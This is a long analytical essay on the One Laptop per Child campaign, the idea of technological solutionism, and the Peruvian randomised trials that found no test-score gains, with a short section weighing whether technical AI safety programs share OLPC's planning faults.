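# One Laptop per Child, failed digital development projects and the charge of solutionism

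## What One Laptop per Child promised and delivered

One Laptop per Child (OLPC) was a nonprofit campaign to give every child in the developing world a cheap laptop. Nicholas Negroponte, the founding chairman of the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), announced it at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2005. He promised a $100 machine when a typical laptop cost more than $1,000, and he expected governments to order hundreds of millions. Governments and donors eventually took about three million, most of them for Uruguay and Peru. Later trials in Peru found no gain in test scores. Critics have since made the campaign a standard example of solutionism, which means assuming that a technical product can solve a social or institutional problem before asking what the problem is.

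### Papert's theory and the pencil argument

The campaign's theory came from Seymour Papert, Negroponte's colleague at MIT, who had argued since the late 1960s for giving children free access to computers. Negroponte called OLPC "the life's work of Seymour Papert", according to Morgan Ames, a historian of the project, in Jenkins's *Interview with Morgan G. Ames on 'The Charisma Machine'*. Papert's theory, constructionism, holds that people learn especially well while making something that others can see. The examples in *Situating Constructionism* run from a sand castle to a theory of the universe. Papert contrasted constructionism with "instructionism", his word for the belief that the way to improve learning must be to improve teaching. In his *Children's Machine* he rejected that belief but did not dismiss teaching as worthless.

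Papert valued computers because a child who programs one is making something. He helped to develop Logo, a programming language in which children could explore mathematical ideas by playing with them. *Computers in the Classroom* (Papert, 1996) tells the story of Bill, a teenager in rural Maine who had almost given up on learning. Over six weeks in a summer program, Bill designed and built computer-controlled, motorised LEGO vehicles and sought out the physics, programming and mathematics he needed. He had a computer whenever he needed one, but he also had a stipend and a group of knowledgeable people to work with, so we can't tell from his story how much the computer helped him and how much the people did.

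The same essay opens with a parable that Papert had used since the early days of computers. The people of an imaginary country, Foobar, have poetry, philosophy and science but no writing until someone invents it. The cautious government puts one pencil and one pad of paper in each classroom, and psychologists measure the effect. In Papert's early version, the Foobarians concluded that pencils do not contribute to learning. By 1996 he feared a worse ending, in which the schools find trivial uses for their few pencils and start a course in "pencil literacy". He was criticizing the school computer lab, where children got a few hours a week with the machines and "computer literacy" became one more subject.

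Papert concluded from this that sharing a computer defeats its purpose, and that a trial with too few computers proves nothing about computers. He also made the point about trials in The Daily Papert's *New Theories for New Learnings*, arguing that experiments with one pencil per class have no bearing on what pencils do in a culture that has absorbed them. An hour a week in a lab is indeed a poor guide to having a machine all day. But anyone who accepts his argument can use it to dismiss almost any small trial with a disappointing result. It also depends on the assumption that a computer is to learning as a pencil is to writing, which is the very thing that needs to be found out.

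The comparison with pencils also ignores the difference in price. For American schools, Papert estimated that a suitable computer would cost less than $500 to make, perhaps $200 with a national effort, and would last more than five years. That came to at most $100 a year, or about 1.5 percent of direct spending on public schooling. In a country that spent $200 a year on each child's schooling, the same $100 would have taken half the budget. A laptop for the poorest countries had to be much cheaper than the one Papert described, and Negroponte took on that problem.

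### The plan of 2005

In autumn 2005, Negroponte set out the plan at length in a lecture to the Carnegie Council, a New York institution concerned with ethics and international affairs. "This is really an education project; not a laptop project," he said. He supported it with four cases from his and Papert's past work.

In 1982 the two men had placed a couple of hundred Apple computers, donated by Steve Jobs, in schools outside Dakar in Senegal. Negroponte recalled that the children played them "like pianos" and that he could see no difference between them and children in the suburbs of Boston. In Costa Rica, by his account, Oscar Arias included computers for schools in his presidential campaign in the 1980s, and the Costa Ricans gave the work to an organisation outside the government so that it continued when the government changed. In Cambodia, in the late 1990s and early 2000s, Negroponte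 and his wife built schools in villages without electricity, and their son set up the internet connection and handed out laptops. At first no child opened one at home, because the parents feared being held responsible if it broke. After the son reassured them, the families were delighted, because the screen was the brightest light in the house.

Maine was the largest recent case and the closest to what Negroponte proposed. Papert had told the pencil story to Governor Angus King, and in 2002 the state began giving pupils Apple laptops to take home. Negroponte reported that truancy in the grades with laptops had fallen almost to zero, that far more parents came to meet teachers, and that teachers found their pupils more motivated.

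These stories are encouraging, and the one from Cambodia shows that Negroponte knew a laptop could sit unopened for reasons unrelated to its design. But they are weak evidence about learning, because he gave no test results for any of the four places and did not compare them with similar schools without laptops. Maine was also a less exact precedent than it sounded. Warschauer and Ames (2010), in *Can One Laptop per Child Save the World's Poor?*, point out that in most laptop programs of that generation, schools owned and maintained the machines, started with older pupils, and combined the laptops with technical support, teacher training and curriculum changes.

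Negroponte said that half the price of an ordinary laptop went on sales, marketing, distribution and profit, and that a nonprofit selling to governments would have none of those costs. Half of what remained was the display, which his engineers knew how to make for $35. A company that saved $10 on a part would try to keep the money for its shareholders, whereas OLPC would take it off the price. He therefore declined to quote a fixed price, saying the laptop might start at $115.20 and would get cheaper after that. One of the five manufacturers then bidding had offered $104.

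Nicholas Negroponte planned for education ministries to buy the laptops and hand them out free, as they did textbooks or uniforms. He estimated that even the poorest country spent about $200 a year on each child's education. A $100 laptop that lasted five years would cost $20 a year, a tenth of that amount, and he thought most countries could find the money themselves.

Negroponte's plan for OLPC depended on scale. The project would start in five or six large countries at once, and he named Egypt, Nigeria, Brazil, China, India and Thailand. Each would take 5 or 10 million machines. In the second year production might reach 200 million, enough for a fifth of the world's children, at a time when the whole industry was making just under 50 million laptops a year. Negroponte wanted this volume to influence suppliers as well as to get a discount on parts. He described asking a dominant maker of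 projector chips for a cheap, low-quality version. The company replied that this did not fit its strategy, but wavered when he said he needed 150 million a year.

He was ambivalent about teachers. He wanted their support for OLPC, but said they were not "the major agents of change" because the children were doing most of it. He also said that the rollout would be harder than building the laptop and would differ in each country. He proposed a cascade to train teachers, starting with an MIT expert who would spend three weeks with thirty of Brazil's best. Perhaps twenty-five of them would become good enough to train thirty more each, and so on. He said four rounds would yield over 100,000 trained teachers. Twenty-five to the fourth power is about 390,000, so the arithmetic works if the fourth round of trainers is as good as the first.

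### The laptop and its rules

Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General of the United Nations, unveiled a prototype of OLPC's laptop, the XO, in November 2005. *Children, Computers and Powerful Ideas* records that Negroponte was by then using Papert's comparison, describing laptops, like pencils, as "tools to think with". Quanta, a Taiwanese company that builds computers for other firms, began mass-producing the XO two years later.

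Even critics of the campaign admired the engineering. The XO had a sealed case and a rubber keyboard to keep out dirt and water, and a screen that a child could read in direct sunlight. It used little power and had no motor-driven parts. Its antennas connected nearby laptops in a mesh network, passing data between them so that a group could share one internet connection. The software was a reduced version of the Linux operating system with an interface called Sugar, which replaced files and folders with a journal of the child's activities and had a key for viewing the code of a running program. The built-in hand crank, which Negroponte had called "very important", was dropped, and LSE (2021) notes that the laptops needed electricity in practice.

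Stanford University's *The XO Launch* (2007) lists five principles that accompanied the laptop: child ownership, low ages, saturation, connection, and free and open source. Ownership meant that the laptop belonged to the child and went home at night, which OLPC reasoned would benefit the whole family. Low ages meant six to twelve. Saturation meant that, as a condition of supply, every child of primary-school age in a school or community would get a laptop. Connection covered both the laptops' mesh network and the internet, and free and open source meant software that anyone could inspect and change.

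Negroponte rejected pilot projects and controlled evaluations, and asked an audience to imagine someone proposing them for electricity. Warschauer and Ames quote him as finding it "unbelievably amazing" that anybody could call the impact of laptops unclear. Papert had argued that a trial with too few machines could not settle the question, but Negroponte went further and denied that the question was open.

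### Orders, prices and rivals

At first OLPC offered the XO only to governments, with a minimum order of one million. Governments promised to buy that many, but none did. OLPC cut the minimum to 250,000 in April 2007 and later dropped it altogether (Kraemer, Dedrick and Sharma, *One laptop per child*, 2009).

The large orders that OLPC expected from Nigeria, Libya and Brazil fell through. In May 2007 the foundation said that Nigeria alone had ordered a million laptops (Education Week, 2007), when about 200 had reached a primary school in Abuja. The order was in fact a pledge by a president who then left office, and the next government did not honour it, partly because the price had gone up. Libya had planned to buy up to 1.2 million, but its officials worried that the XO did not run Windows and that OLPC would not itself provide service, teacher training or upgrades. They chose a machine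 from the chip maker Intel, which also offered donated laptops and training. Brazil's expected order of a million lapsed too. India's education ministry had declined from the start, mainly because it preferred to spend the money on other things.

By early 2009, the launch that Negroponte had described at the Carnegie Council had not happened. Of the six countries he named, only Brazil and India appear in Kraemer and colleagues' table of XO distribution, with 2,600 and 505 laptops by OLPC's own count.

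The countries that did buy were smaller. Uruguay placed the first full order, for 100,000 laptops, in October 2007. Peru followed within weeks; iTnews' *Peru signs major OLPC laptop order* put its purchase at 260,000 and reported that the Mexican billionaire Carlos Slim, an old friend of Negroponte's, was taking another 50,000. Negroponte lowered his sales target. The Honolulu Advertiser's *Laptops for the poor prove their worth* reported that in December 2007 he hoped to sell at least 1.5 million by the following November. Quanta had made 370,500 by the third quarter of 2008. OLPC also sold to the public in rich countries through Give One Get One, in which a buyer paid $399 for two laptops and OLPC sent one of them to a child in a poor country. The first round, at the end of 2007, sold about 167,000 laptops, and a second round a year later sold 12,500.

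The price never came near $100. It was $175 in May 2007 and $188 when mass production began, and by 2009 OLPC's website listed $199. These prices exclude the cost of running a laptop program. Warschauer and Ames cite an estimate of about $75 per pupil per year for the laptop, infrastructure and other expenses, and compare it with Rwanda's total spending on primary education, about $109 per pupil per year. Negroponte's figure of $20 a year had covered only the hardware, at a price OLPC could not reach. Ames (2021) adds that even some projects that had started well eventually failed because of maintenance and repair.

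In his 2005 lecture Negroponte had said that nobody stood to lose from OLPC, and when a friend warned him that Microsoft might build its own $100 laptop he had answered, "What better news on the planet could there be?" The industry's leaders at first ridiculed the XO. Craig Barrett of Intel called it a "gadget", and Bill Gates advised people to "get a decent computer". Their companies then started to compete with it. In 2006 Intel brought out the Classmate, a small laptop for schools in developing countries. At $230 to $300 it cost more than the XO, but it could run Windows and had a large company behind it. Intel marketed it aggressively in Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan, some of the countries OLPC was counting on, and Negroponte accused Intel of trying to destroy his project. Intel still joined OLPC in July 2007, but left early the next year after a dispute over an agreement not to disparage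 each other's products. Microsoft offered governments Windows and a student version of Office for $3 a copy. Some governments also wanted Windows on the XO, and in 2008 OLPC gave in, which dismayed staff who saw open-source software as part of the project's purpose.

Other manufacturers saw a consumer market for small, cheap laptops. Asustek of Taiwan introduced the Eee PC in 2007 and sold more than 300,000 in four months. Acer, Dell, Hewlett-Packard and others followed, and the industry sold 10 million of these laptops, soon known as netbooks, in 2008. Kraemer and colleagues credit OLPC with helping to start this trend, though they doubt that commercial firms could ever profitably supply the poorest children. Rivals also overtook OLPC in school laptops. By the middle of 2012, Intel said it had shipped more than 7 million, about a third of them to Argentina (Education Week, 2012), compared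 with about 2.5 million XOs.

Ames is more cautious about OLPC's longer legacy. In an interview for *What Happened to the ‘$100 Laptop’?* (Young, 2019), she acknowledged that OLPC had probably helped popularise the idea of one computer per pupil. But she would not credit it for Chromebooks, the cheap laptops now common in American schools, because they depend on cloud storage and steady internet connections, which did not come from OLPC.

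### Counting the laptops

It is hard to establish how many XOs children received because OLPC's published totals combine machines "delivered, shipped or ordered". Kraemer and colleagues searched press reports, project websites and presentations to find out how many were in use around the end of 2008.

| Country | XOs on OLPC's website | Deployments that Kraemer and colleagues could find |
|---|---|---|
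| Uruguay | 202,000 | 150,000 |
| Peru | 145,000 | 40,000, with 100,000 in distribution |
| Mexico | 50,000 | 50,000, just starting to ship |
| Rwanda | 16,000 | 10,000 arrived, not yet deployed |
| Haiti | 13,000 | dozens |
| Afghanistan | 11,000 | 450 |

Some of the gap is the time it takes to move laptops into the Andes, but some laptops never arrived. The United States government bought 8,080 XOs for children in Iraq, and Warschauer and Ames report that none reached them. A businessman in Basra bought half at auction for $10.88 each, and nobody could account for the rest.

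According to Warschauer and Ames's figures, countries had received or ordered about 1.5 million laptops by August 2010. Negroponte had predicted 100 to 150 million by 2008. More than 80 percent of the laptops had gone to countries that the World Bank classes as high or upper-middle income, in contrast to the villages in Negroponte's lecture. Only Uruguay and the Pacific island of Niue, which had about 500 school-age children, had supplied every primary school.

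In early 2011 OLPC's leaders said that 2.1 million children and teachers had an XO laptop. Derndorfer (2011), in *How Many XOs?*, a mailing-list exchange among people working on the project, objected that this was plainly untrue. Another participant suggested subtracting 100,000 to 200,000 for laptops still at the factory or in transit. A lower estimate in the exchange put the number of actual users at 1.5 million at best, on the grounds that Peru had only 250,000 machines in the field in August 2010 and could hardly have handed out another 620,000 since. By January 2012 OLPC was giving a total of roughly 2.5 million, noting that not all of them were in schools.

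According to Ames, Peru and Uruguay account for almost three quarters of all XOs. The Benton Foundation's *Step 1* reports that Uruguay's state program, Plan Ceibal, finished supplying laptops to the public primary schools in October 2009 and had given out more than 500,000 by 2012. Peru bought more, with orders reaching 590,000 by March 2010, as The Standard CIO's *One Laptop per Child entregará 260.000 XO laptops a Perú* (2010) reported. By 2012 it had more than 800,000, at a cost of over $200 million. Peru's later machines went to resource centres in schools rather than to individual children, as OLPC News' *OLPC Peru Passes Uruguay for World's Largest XO Deployment* explained. These centres were much like computer labs, with enough laptops for each child to work alone for at least two hours a week in class time and to use them freely outside it.

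### Decline

OLPC had begun to shrink well before its totals peaked. In January 2009, after its annual budget fell from $12 million to $5 million, it laid off about half its paid staff and left the development of Sugar to volunteers. In 2010 OLPC split its work between the OLPC Association, which handled sales and support from Miami under Rodrigo Arboleda, and the OLPC Foundation, which had new money from the chip maker Marvell to develop a tablet. Negroponte had spoken in 2009 of a second-generation XO that would cost perhaps $75. OLPC cancelled it in favour of the tablet, then dropped the tablet too, and in 2013 released a touchscreen version of the original laptop.

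In March 2014 Wayan Vota of OLPC News, an independent site that had followed the project closely, wrote that OLPC was dead. Gizmodo replied in *One Laptop Per Child Isn’t Quite Dead Yet* that the project still existed in a much reduced form. OLPC's hardware design side closed that year.

A nonprofit called OLPC still operates, but its mission no longer includes designing laptops. On its website, OLPC reports a total of more than 3 million laptops since 2005, slightly above Ames's figure of "just shy of 3 million". Either figure is about 1.5 percent of what Negroponte had thought possible in the second year alone.

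## What solutionism means and what would count as evidence of it

OLPC's critics think the campaign misunderstood the problem it set out to solve, and they call this mistake solutionism. Critics could easily say the same of any disappointing technical project, so the charge is only worth testing if it would not apply to some projects that failed.

### Morozov's definition

The technology critic Evgeny Morozov popularised the term "solutionism" with *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013). In the extract that Policy Options published, he describes it as recasting complex social situations as neatly defined problems with computable solutions, or as processes that the right algorithm could optimise. He took the word from architecture and urban planning, and quotes the design theorist Michael Dobbins as saying that solutionism reaches "for the answer before the questions have been fully asked".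 Sætra and Selinger (2024), in *Technological Remedies for Social Problems*, find an earlier use in a 1957 book by the political scientist Samuel Huntington.

If a government that wants poor children to learn more first asks why they learn so little, it may find that many are too ill to come to school. It is unlikely to discover this if it starts with laptops as the solution. Warschauer and Ames cite a deworming program in Kenya that raised school participation by 14 percent for 50 cents per pupil per year.

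Morozov also holds that much of what solutionists want to fix, such as inefficiency and ambiguity in politics, is not a problem. This point doesn't apply to OLPC, since nobody in the dispute defends bad schooling. His more relevant claim is that a solutionist product may well work, but by then it is solving a different problem from the original one. His example is online university courses in which students grade each other's work. The courses may teach hundreds of thousands of people new facts, but he doubts they can teach critical thinking, which is what he takes education to mean. He adds that quick, cheap results can draw support away from slower, more demanding reforms, so a solutionist project can do harm even when its product works.

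Morozov calls the term solutionism "unabashedly pejorative". Sætra and Selinger argue that this is a mistake, because he includes judgements about motives, politics and likely results in the definition, so anyone who uses the word has already condemned the project. They add that outsiders rarely know an entrepreneur's motives, and that a diagnosis that looks wrong may be an original one that critics have not yet understood. They define techno-solutionism neutrally, as an optimistic, technology-driven way of tackling social problems that typically involves changing social norms. OLPC easily fits this definition, but calling it solutionist in this sense is not a criticism. Negroponte wanted to change how children learned, and according to McCray's *Selling a Charismatic Technology* (2020), he called the laptops "Trojan horses" that would bring constructionism into foreign classrooms.

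A more useful meaning, between these two, is settling on a technical product for a social or institutional problem before asking what the problem consists of. This is a fault in planning, and a project planned this way may still succeed. Starting with a hunch is not enough to qualify, because everyone starts from some guess about what is wrong. In *The Folly of Technological Solutionism*, a 2013 interview, the anthropologist Schüll suggested that human beings are solutionist by nature, and Morozov agreed that solutionism is part of normal problem-solving. The fault is committing a great deal of other people's money to a guess without checking it.

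### Technological fixes, determinism and bad luck

The physicist Alvin Weinberg popularised the term "technological fix" in the 1960s to describe using engineering to deal with a social problem without having to change how people behave. "One does not wait around trying to change people's minds," he wrote. Sætra and Selinger give the older example of open streetcars, which passengers jumped onto and fell off. Bans and fines did little good, but closing in the streetcars made jumping impossible. The engineer who did this understood the problem and decided that the car was easier to change than the passengers. Weinberg also proposed giving Black Americans air conditioners and free electricity to prevent riots. That proposal looks much more like solutionism, because he seems to have mistaken discomfort for the cause of the unrest.

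OLPC was partly a technological fix, which complicates the charge of solutionism. Warschauer and Ames report that its leaders thought curriculum reform too slow or expensive and saw limited value in training teachers who were often absent or incompetent. In a December 2006 speech in Hong Kong, Negroponte said that a rural teacher might have only a sixth-grade education, and that in some countries as many as a third of teachers never came to school. It is therefore more accurate to criticize OLPC's leaders for assuming, without checking, that a laptop could get around bad schools than for failing to notice how bad the schools were.

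Technological determinism is the belief that technology drives society and that its effects follow from the technology itself. Negroponte wrote in 1995 that the digital age was like a force of nature, which nobody could deny or stop. Warschauer and Ames call his view of laptops determinist because it treats a computer as a tool that can be handed out and will have direct, immediate effects, whatever the local politics. They prefer the account of Rob Kling, who studied computers in organisations and saw them as part of a network of people, skills and infrastructure. A determinist need not be a solutionist, since someone may believe that television is ruining civilisation and that nothing can be done about it. But a determinist with a product to offer has little reason to study the schools that will receive it, because he expects it to have the same effect everywhere.

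An ordinary project can also fail through bad luck, such as a president leaving office or a larger company giving away a rival product. Both happened to OLPC, and Kraemer and colleagues treat the computer industry's aggressive response as one of the two main reasons for its difficulties. A well-planned project might have lost the same orders. A solutionist project can also succeed, for example if a donor who has asked no questions sends laptops to a school that already has good teachers, reliable electricity and a repair shop, and lacks only computers.

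Failure alone therefore does not prove solutionism. The evidence must come from what the sponsors asked, tested and budgeted for beforehand, and from how they responded to bad news. Criticism made before the results were known is useful because hindsight cannot have shaped it. Winston (2007) made essentially this charge in *Let Them Eat Laptops*, calling it "technicism". In his account, Negroponte reasoned that development depends on education, that computers can provide education, and that the way to repair education in poor countries is therefore with computers. The claim that needed testing was that computers can provide education.

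### The argument from OLPC to AI safety

Some people see the case of OLPC as a warning for technical AI safety programs, which are organised efforts to make AI systems safe by technical means, such as training methods, evaluations or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). The argument has five steps:

1. OLPC did not achieve what it promised.
2. It failed because it took a problem of schools and institutions for a lack of devices.
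3. Other digital development projects failed for the same reason.
4. Technical AI safety programs share the features that caused the failure.
5. So they risk failing in the same ways.

OLPC promised both a very large number of cheap laptops and an improvement in children's learning. It fell short on both, possibly for different reasons. Competition from Intel helps to explain why governments bought so few XO laptops, but not why pupils in Peru who received one scored no better in tests. The charge of solutionism is mainly about the failure to improve learning.

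Step 2 combines a claim about what OLPC's leaders believed with a claim about what caused the failure. They could have been careless about the schools and still have failed for another reason, such as a bad touchpad. To show that the carelessness mattered, one would compare places that received only the laptop with places that also received its complements, the trained teachers, repair, electricity and software it needs to be effective. If pupils did no better with the complements, the lack of them does not explain the failure.

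The claim about other projects is vulnerable to selection bias, because critics of solutionism tend to collect failures, and a list of failures will support almost any theory of why projects fail. A fair test has to include projects that succeeded despite ignoring the institutions, as well as careful projects that failed.

The comparison with AI safety works only if the features it shares with OLPC caused OLPC's problems. OLPC had confident engineers and the backing of a famous university, but many successful projects have these too. Machine learning researchers already describe a "solutionism trap" in their own field, and *AI for the Common Good?!* (Berendt, 2018) names the engineer's "solutionism mindset" as an obstacle to AI projects meant to benefit society. Berendt looked at 99 conference contributions on such projects and concluded that researchers do not ask often enough what the problem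 is and who defines it. But those projects apply AI to areas such as health and education, and making AI itself safe is a different task. Even if all four premises hold, they show only that AI safety programs run a risk.

### What OLPC's leaders said

The strongest evidence for the charge is Negroponte's comparison of laptops to electricity in a speech in Washington on 15 September 2009, which Warschauer and Ames quote at length. He said that pilots, careful measurement and control groups sound reasonable until you learn that the technology is electricity, and he thought laptops needed no such test either.

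Negroponte's reason was urgency. If laptops are certain to help, each year of trials delays that help by a year. But a trial would find out whether they help. Nobody needs a control group to learn that a lamp gives light, but it is fair to ask whether electric light makes the pupils of a particular school better readers. It may not if the school has no books. Negroponte inferred that laptops teach from the fact that they work. By 2009, well over 100,000 children in Uruguay already had an XO, so measurement need not have delayed anyone. Warschauer and Ames also think that more pilots would have exposed faults in the machine, including a keyboard membrane that wore through in normal use.

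Negroponte had taken the same position with buyers. McCray quotes him telling a TED conference that the laptop project "is not something you have to test", and that countries wanting to try three or four thousand machines should go to the back of the line. The original minimum order of one million was consistent with this position. But several countries did run pilots, so the refusal was less firm in practice than in his speeches.

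Two other remarks by Negroponte concern the support children would need besides a laptop. At a conference in Munich in 2007, he said that the work was not about training teachers, building schools, or curriculum and content, but about "leveraging the children themselves". Kraemer and colleagues take this to mean that he doubted whether teachers were needed. He was contrasting OLPC with Hewlett-Packard's programs, so he may have meant only that other organisations could take care of the teachers. That reading is harder to apply to his remark at Lake Tahoe in August 2010, when he had several years of deployments to learn from, that "you can give a kid a laptop that's connected and walk away".

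Papert was just as confident, saying in 2006 that tens of millions of people had bought computers and learned to use them without a teacher, and that children would learn the same way. But those people had wanted a computer enough to pay for one, and learning to use a computer is different from learning mathematics with it.

OLPC's charter denied that the project was "at heart, a technology program", but this is weak evidence against the charge of solutionism, because a solutionist can sincerely want better education. Negroponte's 2005 plan to train teachers in a cascade is stronger evidence, because someone who thought laptops worked unaided would not have proposed it. He also told the Carnegie Council that 80 percent of Maine's teachers had been very apprehensive at first and that almost all had changed their minds, so he knew that their attitude mattered.

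A member of that audience, who had spent two years refurbishing computers for schools and families in West Philadelphia, put the critics' question to Negroponte directly. The questioner said the teachers there saw a problem of literacy, not technology. The children could use animation software, but they couldn't write. Negroponte answered with a story from a Harlem school in the 1970s. Visitors from the National Science Foundation watched an eleven-year-old called Enrique look something up in a computer manual. The principal told them it couldn't have been Enrique, who was about to go to a special school because he couldn't read. Enrique agreed that he couldn't read, and said that using the manual "was not reading".

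Negroponte did have a view of the problem. He thought that children failed to learn because school gave them nothing they wanted to know, and that a computer would. This is a serious idea about education, and it counts against the simplest version of the charge of solutionism. But he supported it with the example of one boy, Enrique, and rejected the kind of study that could have shown how many other children were like Enrique.

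Walter Bender, OLPC's president of software and content, left in 2008 after disagreements with Negroponte. In October 2010, two months after the remark about walking away, Bender said that "Building a learning environment is hard work" and that giving computers to children was not an adequate story. He wanted a prolonged community effort that covered infrastructure, logistics, training and teaching methods as well as software. Warschauer and Ames report that he agreed to work with the OLPC Association only after it assured him that it was committed to support in the field. But according to McCray, Bender's 2013 book presents a school visit in Paraguay as proof that the project worked, although the visit was highly scripted and his account leaves out the adult trainers who made it possible.

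The charge therefore fits Negroponte, especially on testing, much better than it fits everyone who worked on OLPC. It does not automatically apply to the governments that bought the laptops, which made their own plans. Judging anyone by speeches is also risky. Schüll criticised Morozov for condemning people who track their own health data based on their movement's manifestos, when those she had met were far more self-critical. Negroponte's speeches were sales pitches, which leave out difficulties.

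### Why the promise persuaded people

Negroponte's case won backers quickly. By his account at the Carnegie Council, the chip maker AMD agreed to support OLPC in less than 24 hours, Rupert Murdoch in less than 48, and Google in five days. Ames, in *Charismatic Technology* (2015), explains this appeal with the sociologist Max Weber's idea of charisma, the authority that followers grant to a leader whom they believe to have extraordinary powers. Ames applies the idea to objects. A charismatic technology holds people through what it promises to do, and believers stay loyal even when it fails to do so.

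The XO's hand crank is a good example. At the unveiling in 2005, Negroponte said one minute of cranking would give forty minutes of power. Kofi Annan tried it and the crank came off. Ames found that no working prototype ever had one, yet journalists were still mentioning it ten years later. The key that displayed a program's code also won great praise. It often did not work, and Ames never saw anyone use it in months of watching children with the laptops.

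Ames thinks such promises persuade because they agree with what the audience already believes. OLPC's supporters in the technology industry believed that children are born tinkerers, that school is a dull factory, and that computers set people free. These beliefs matched the story many programmers told about themselves, that they had learned to program alone, in spite of school. When Ames asked them about it, she found that they had grown up in stable, middle-class homes, often with a father who was a programmer or engineer. Many also admitted that they had been unusual and that other children with the same access to a computer had been much less interested, so they were generalising from the few who had taken to it.

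Ames (2019), in *The Charisma Machine*, adds a reason unrelated to childhood, which is that reformers need attention and money, and showy projects attract both. A campaign for repair workers and ten years of teacher training would have found it harder to win support at Davos.

Ames's theory of charismatic technology explains why people believed in OLPC, but, as she acknowledges, it does not show that they were wrong. She accepts that many charismatic technologies did eventually change society. Radio, for example, was important even though it disappointed Americans who had expected it in the 1920s to educate the masses and calm political passions. The theory also explains enthusiasm better than it explains the limits of that enthusiasm. OLPC charmed journalists, donors and programmers, but most of the governments that Negroponte courted did not buy the laptops.

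## What the trials in Peru found

Peru, OLPC's largest customer, wanted its laptop program evaluated, although Negroponte thought that laptops needed no testing. In 2008, economists from the Inter-American Development Bank, which lends to governments in the region, visited Peru's education ministry to discuss evaluating an old computer-lab project. Officials told them that they would much rather have a rigorous evaluation of the laptop program, as Ibarrarán recalls in *And the jury is back* (2012). The bank had not financed the program, but its economists designed the evaluation with the ministry in early 2009. However, the ministry ordered hundreds of thousands of laptops before the researchers had tested any pupils.

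Three randomised trials followed, two in rural schools and one in children's homes in Lima. None found a gain in mathematics or reading.

### How a lottery isolates the effect of the laptops

Peru sent its first laptops to small schools in poor regions, so comparing schools that had laptops with schools that did not would have meant comparing poor villages with richer towns. Comparing the same schools before and after would also have been misleading, because results were improving nationally and the laptops could have been credited with the gains. Between 2009 and 2016, the share of Peruvian second-graders who met the national standard rose from 14 to 34 percent in mathematics and from 23 to 46 percent in reading.

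A lottery avoids both problems. The researchers grouped eligible schools by region, size and share of over-age pupils, then randomly chose which schools in each group would get laptops. Because the draw did not depend on how poor a village was or how keen its head teacher was, and there were hundreds of schools, the schools with and without laptops were alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured. Whatever was raising scores across Peru raised them in both sets of schools. Any later difference between them comes from the laptops or from luck, and the researchers can calculate how large a difference luck is likely to produce.

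In its simplest form, the calculation is Y = α + βT + ε. Y is a pupil's test score. T is 1 if the lottery gave the pupil's school laptops and 0 if it did not. α is the average score in the control schools, and ε is everything else that makes pupils' scores differ. β is the effect of the program, the difference between the two groups' average scores.

T records whether a child's school won laptops in the lottery, so a child whose laptop stayed in a cupboard counts as treated. A reader of Ibarrarán's post objected that what matters is the time children spend on the laptop. But a government that buys laptops can't determine how long children use them. Singling out the heavy users would also lose the benefit of random assignment, because children who choose to spend hours on a laptop probably differ from their classmates in other ways.

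The researchers give effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely pupils' scores are spread. On a test with an average of 500 and an SD of 100, about two thirds of pupils typically score between 400 and 600. An effect of 0.05 SD is 5 points, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the ranking to the 52nd percentile. Most education programs have small effects. Evans and Yuan (2022), in *How Big Are Effect Sizes in International Education Studies?*, found a median effect on learning of 0.10 SD in randomised trials in low- and middle-income countries. The Center for Global Development describes a rule of thumb that the economist Matthew Kraft drew from trials in rich countries, under which effects below 0.05 SD are small and those above 0.20 SD are large. These comparisons are rough, since an SD on one test may not represent as much learning as an SD on another.

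### Fifteen months in rural schools

The first trial covered 318 rural primary schools, and Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues published its results in *Technology and Child Development* (2017). Their more detailed 2012 working paper of the same title counted 319 schools. A lottery assigned 209 of the 319 to receive laptops and the other 110 to go without. Most of the laptops arrived around August 2009, and the researchers tested up to fifteen pupils in each school about 15 months later, in October and November 2010.

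The laptops reached the treated schools, which had 1.18 computers per pupil against 0.12 in the control schools. In the week before the survey, 82 percent of pupils in treated schools had used a computer at school and 42 percent had used one at home, compared with 26 and 4 percent in control schools.

The laptops had no detectable effect on test scores. The estimated effect on the average of mathematics and language was 0.003 SD, with a standard error of 0.055 and a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.10 to 0.11 SD. The trial therefore ruled out a gain much above 0.11 SD, but it did not quite rule out 0.10 SD, the median effect that Evans and Yuan found for education programs. In 2012 a defender of OLPC could still have said that the laptops might be as good as a typical education program.

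The rest of the evidence made that unlikely. The researchers also looked for changes that might have led to better scores later, and found very few. Pupils with laptops did not attend school more, spend longer on homework or report more motivation. They did not read more either, although each laptop held about 200 electronic books and only 26 percent of pupils in the control schools had more than five books at home.

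According to records stored on the laptops, almost half the children had started four or more sessions in the previous week, and 15 percent had started none. An average session lasted about 40 minutes, and most took place during school hours. Word processing, browsing, calculation and similar basic functions made up about 45 percent of the applications opened, games 18 percent and music 14 percent. Programming, the activity at the centre of Papert's theory, made up 5 percent. Ibarrarán, one of the researchers, was not surprised by the test results, because the laptops had no software made for teaching mathematics or language and nobody had fitted them into the curriculum.

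The results on general thinking skills were more hopeful. The researchers used three tests: Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which children complete visual patterns; writing as many words as they could beginning with P; and matching symbols to digits at speed. Pupils in treated schools scored between 0.09 and 0.13 SD higher on each, which Cristia and colleagues compared to about five months of normal development. But chance could have produced differences of this size. Even on Raven's test, where the result was clearest, a gap that large would turn up about 5.5 percent of the time if laptops had no effect, just above the usual threshold of 5 percent. The working paper reported "some positive effects" on these skills, but by 2017 Cristia and colleagues were calling the evidence inconclusive.

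Later trials have not settled whether the laptops improved children's thinking. A 2013 survey in other rural schools gave an estimate of 0.14 SD for the three tests combined, about as large as the first result, but the margin of error includes zero. If the laptops did improve children's thinking, their schoolwork did not improve as a result.

Sixth-graders in the treated schools scored higher in mathematics. One subgroup will often stand out by chance when researchers look at several, and Cristia and colleagues said the finding needed further study. Tests of fifth- and sixth-graders in the 2013 survey showed no significant gain in mathematics or reading.

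### Laptops at home in Lima

Fewer than half of the children in the first trial were using a computer at home, so that trial was a poor test of Papert's hope that children would learn by using their own machines freely. *One Laptop per Child at Home* (Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues, 2015) tested home use directly. In mid-2011 the researchers held public lotteries for four XOs per class at 14 low-performing state primary schools in Lima, and invited parents to watch. They gave out 1,048 laptops, each with an illustrated manual, and offered seven weeks of Saturday training, where attendance averaged about 50 percent. They compared the winners with classmates who had entered and lost. They also surveyed 14 schools that received nothing, to see whether the laptops affected the winners' classmates.

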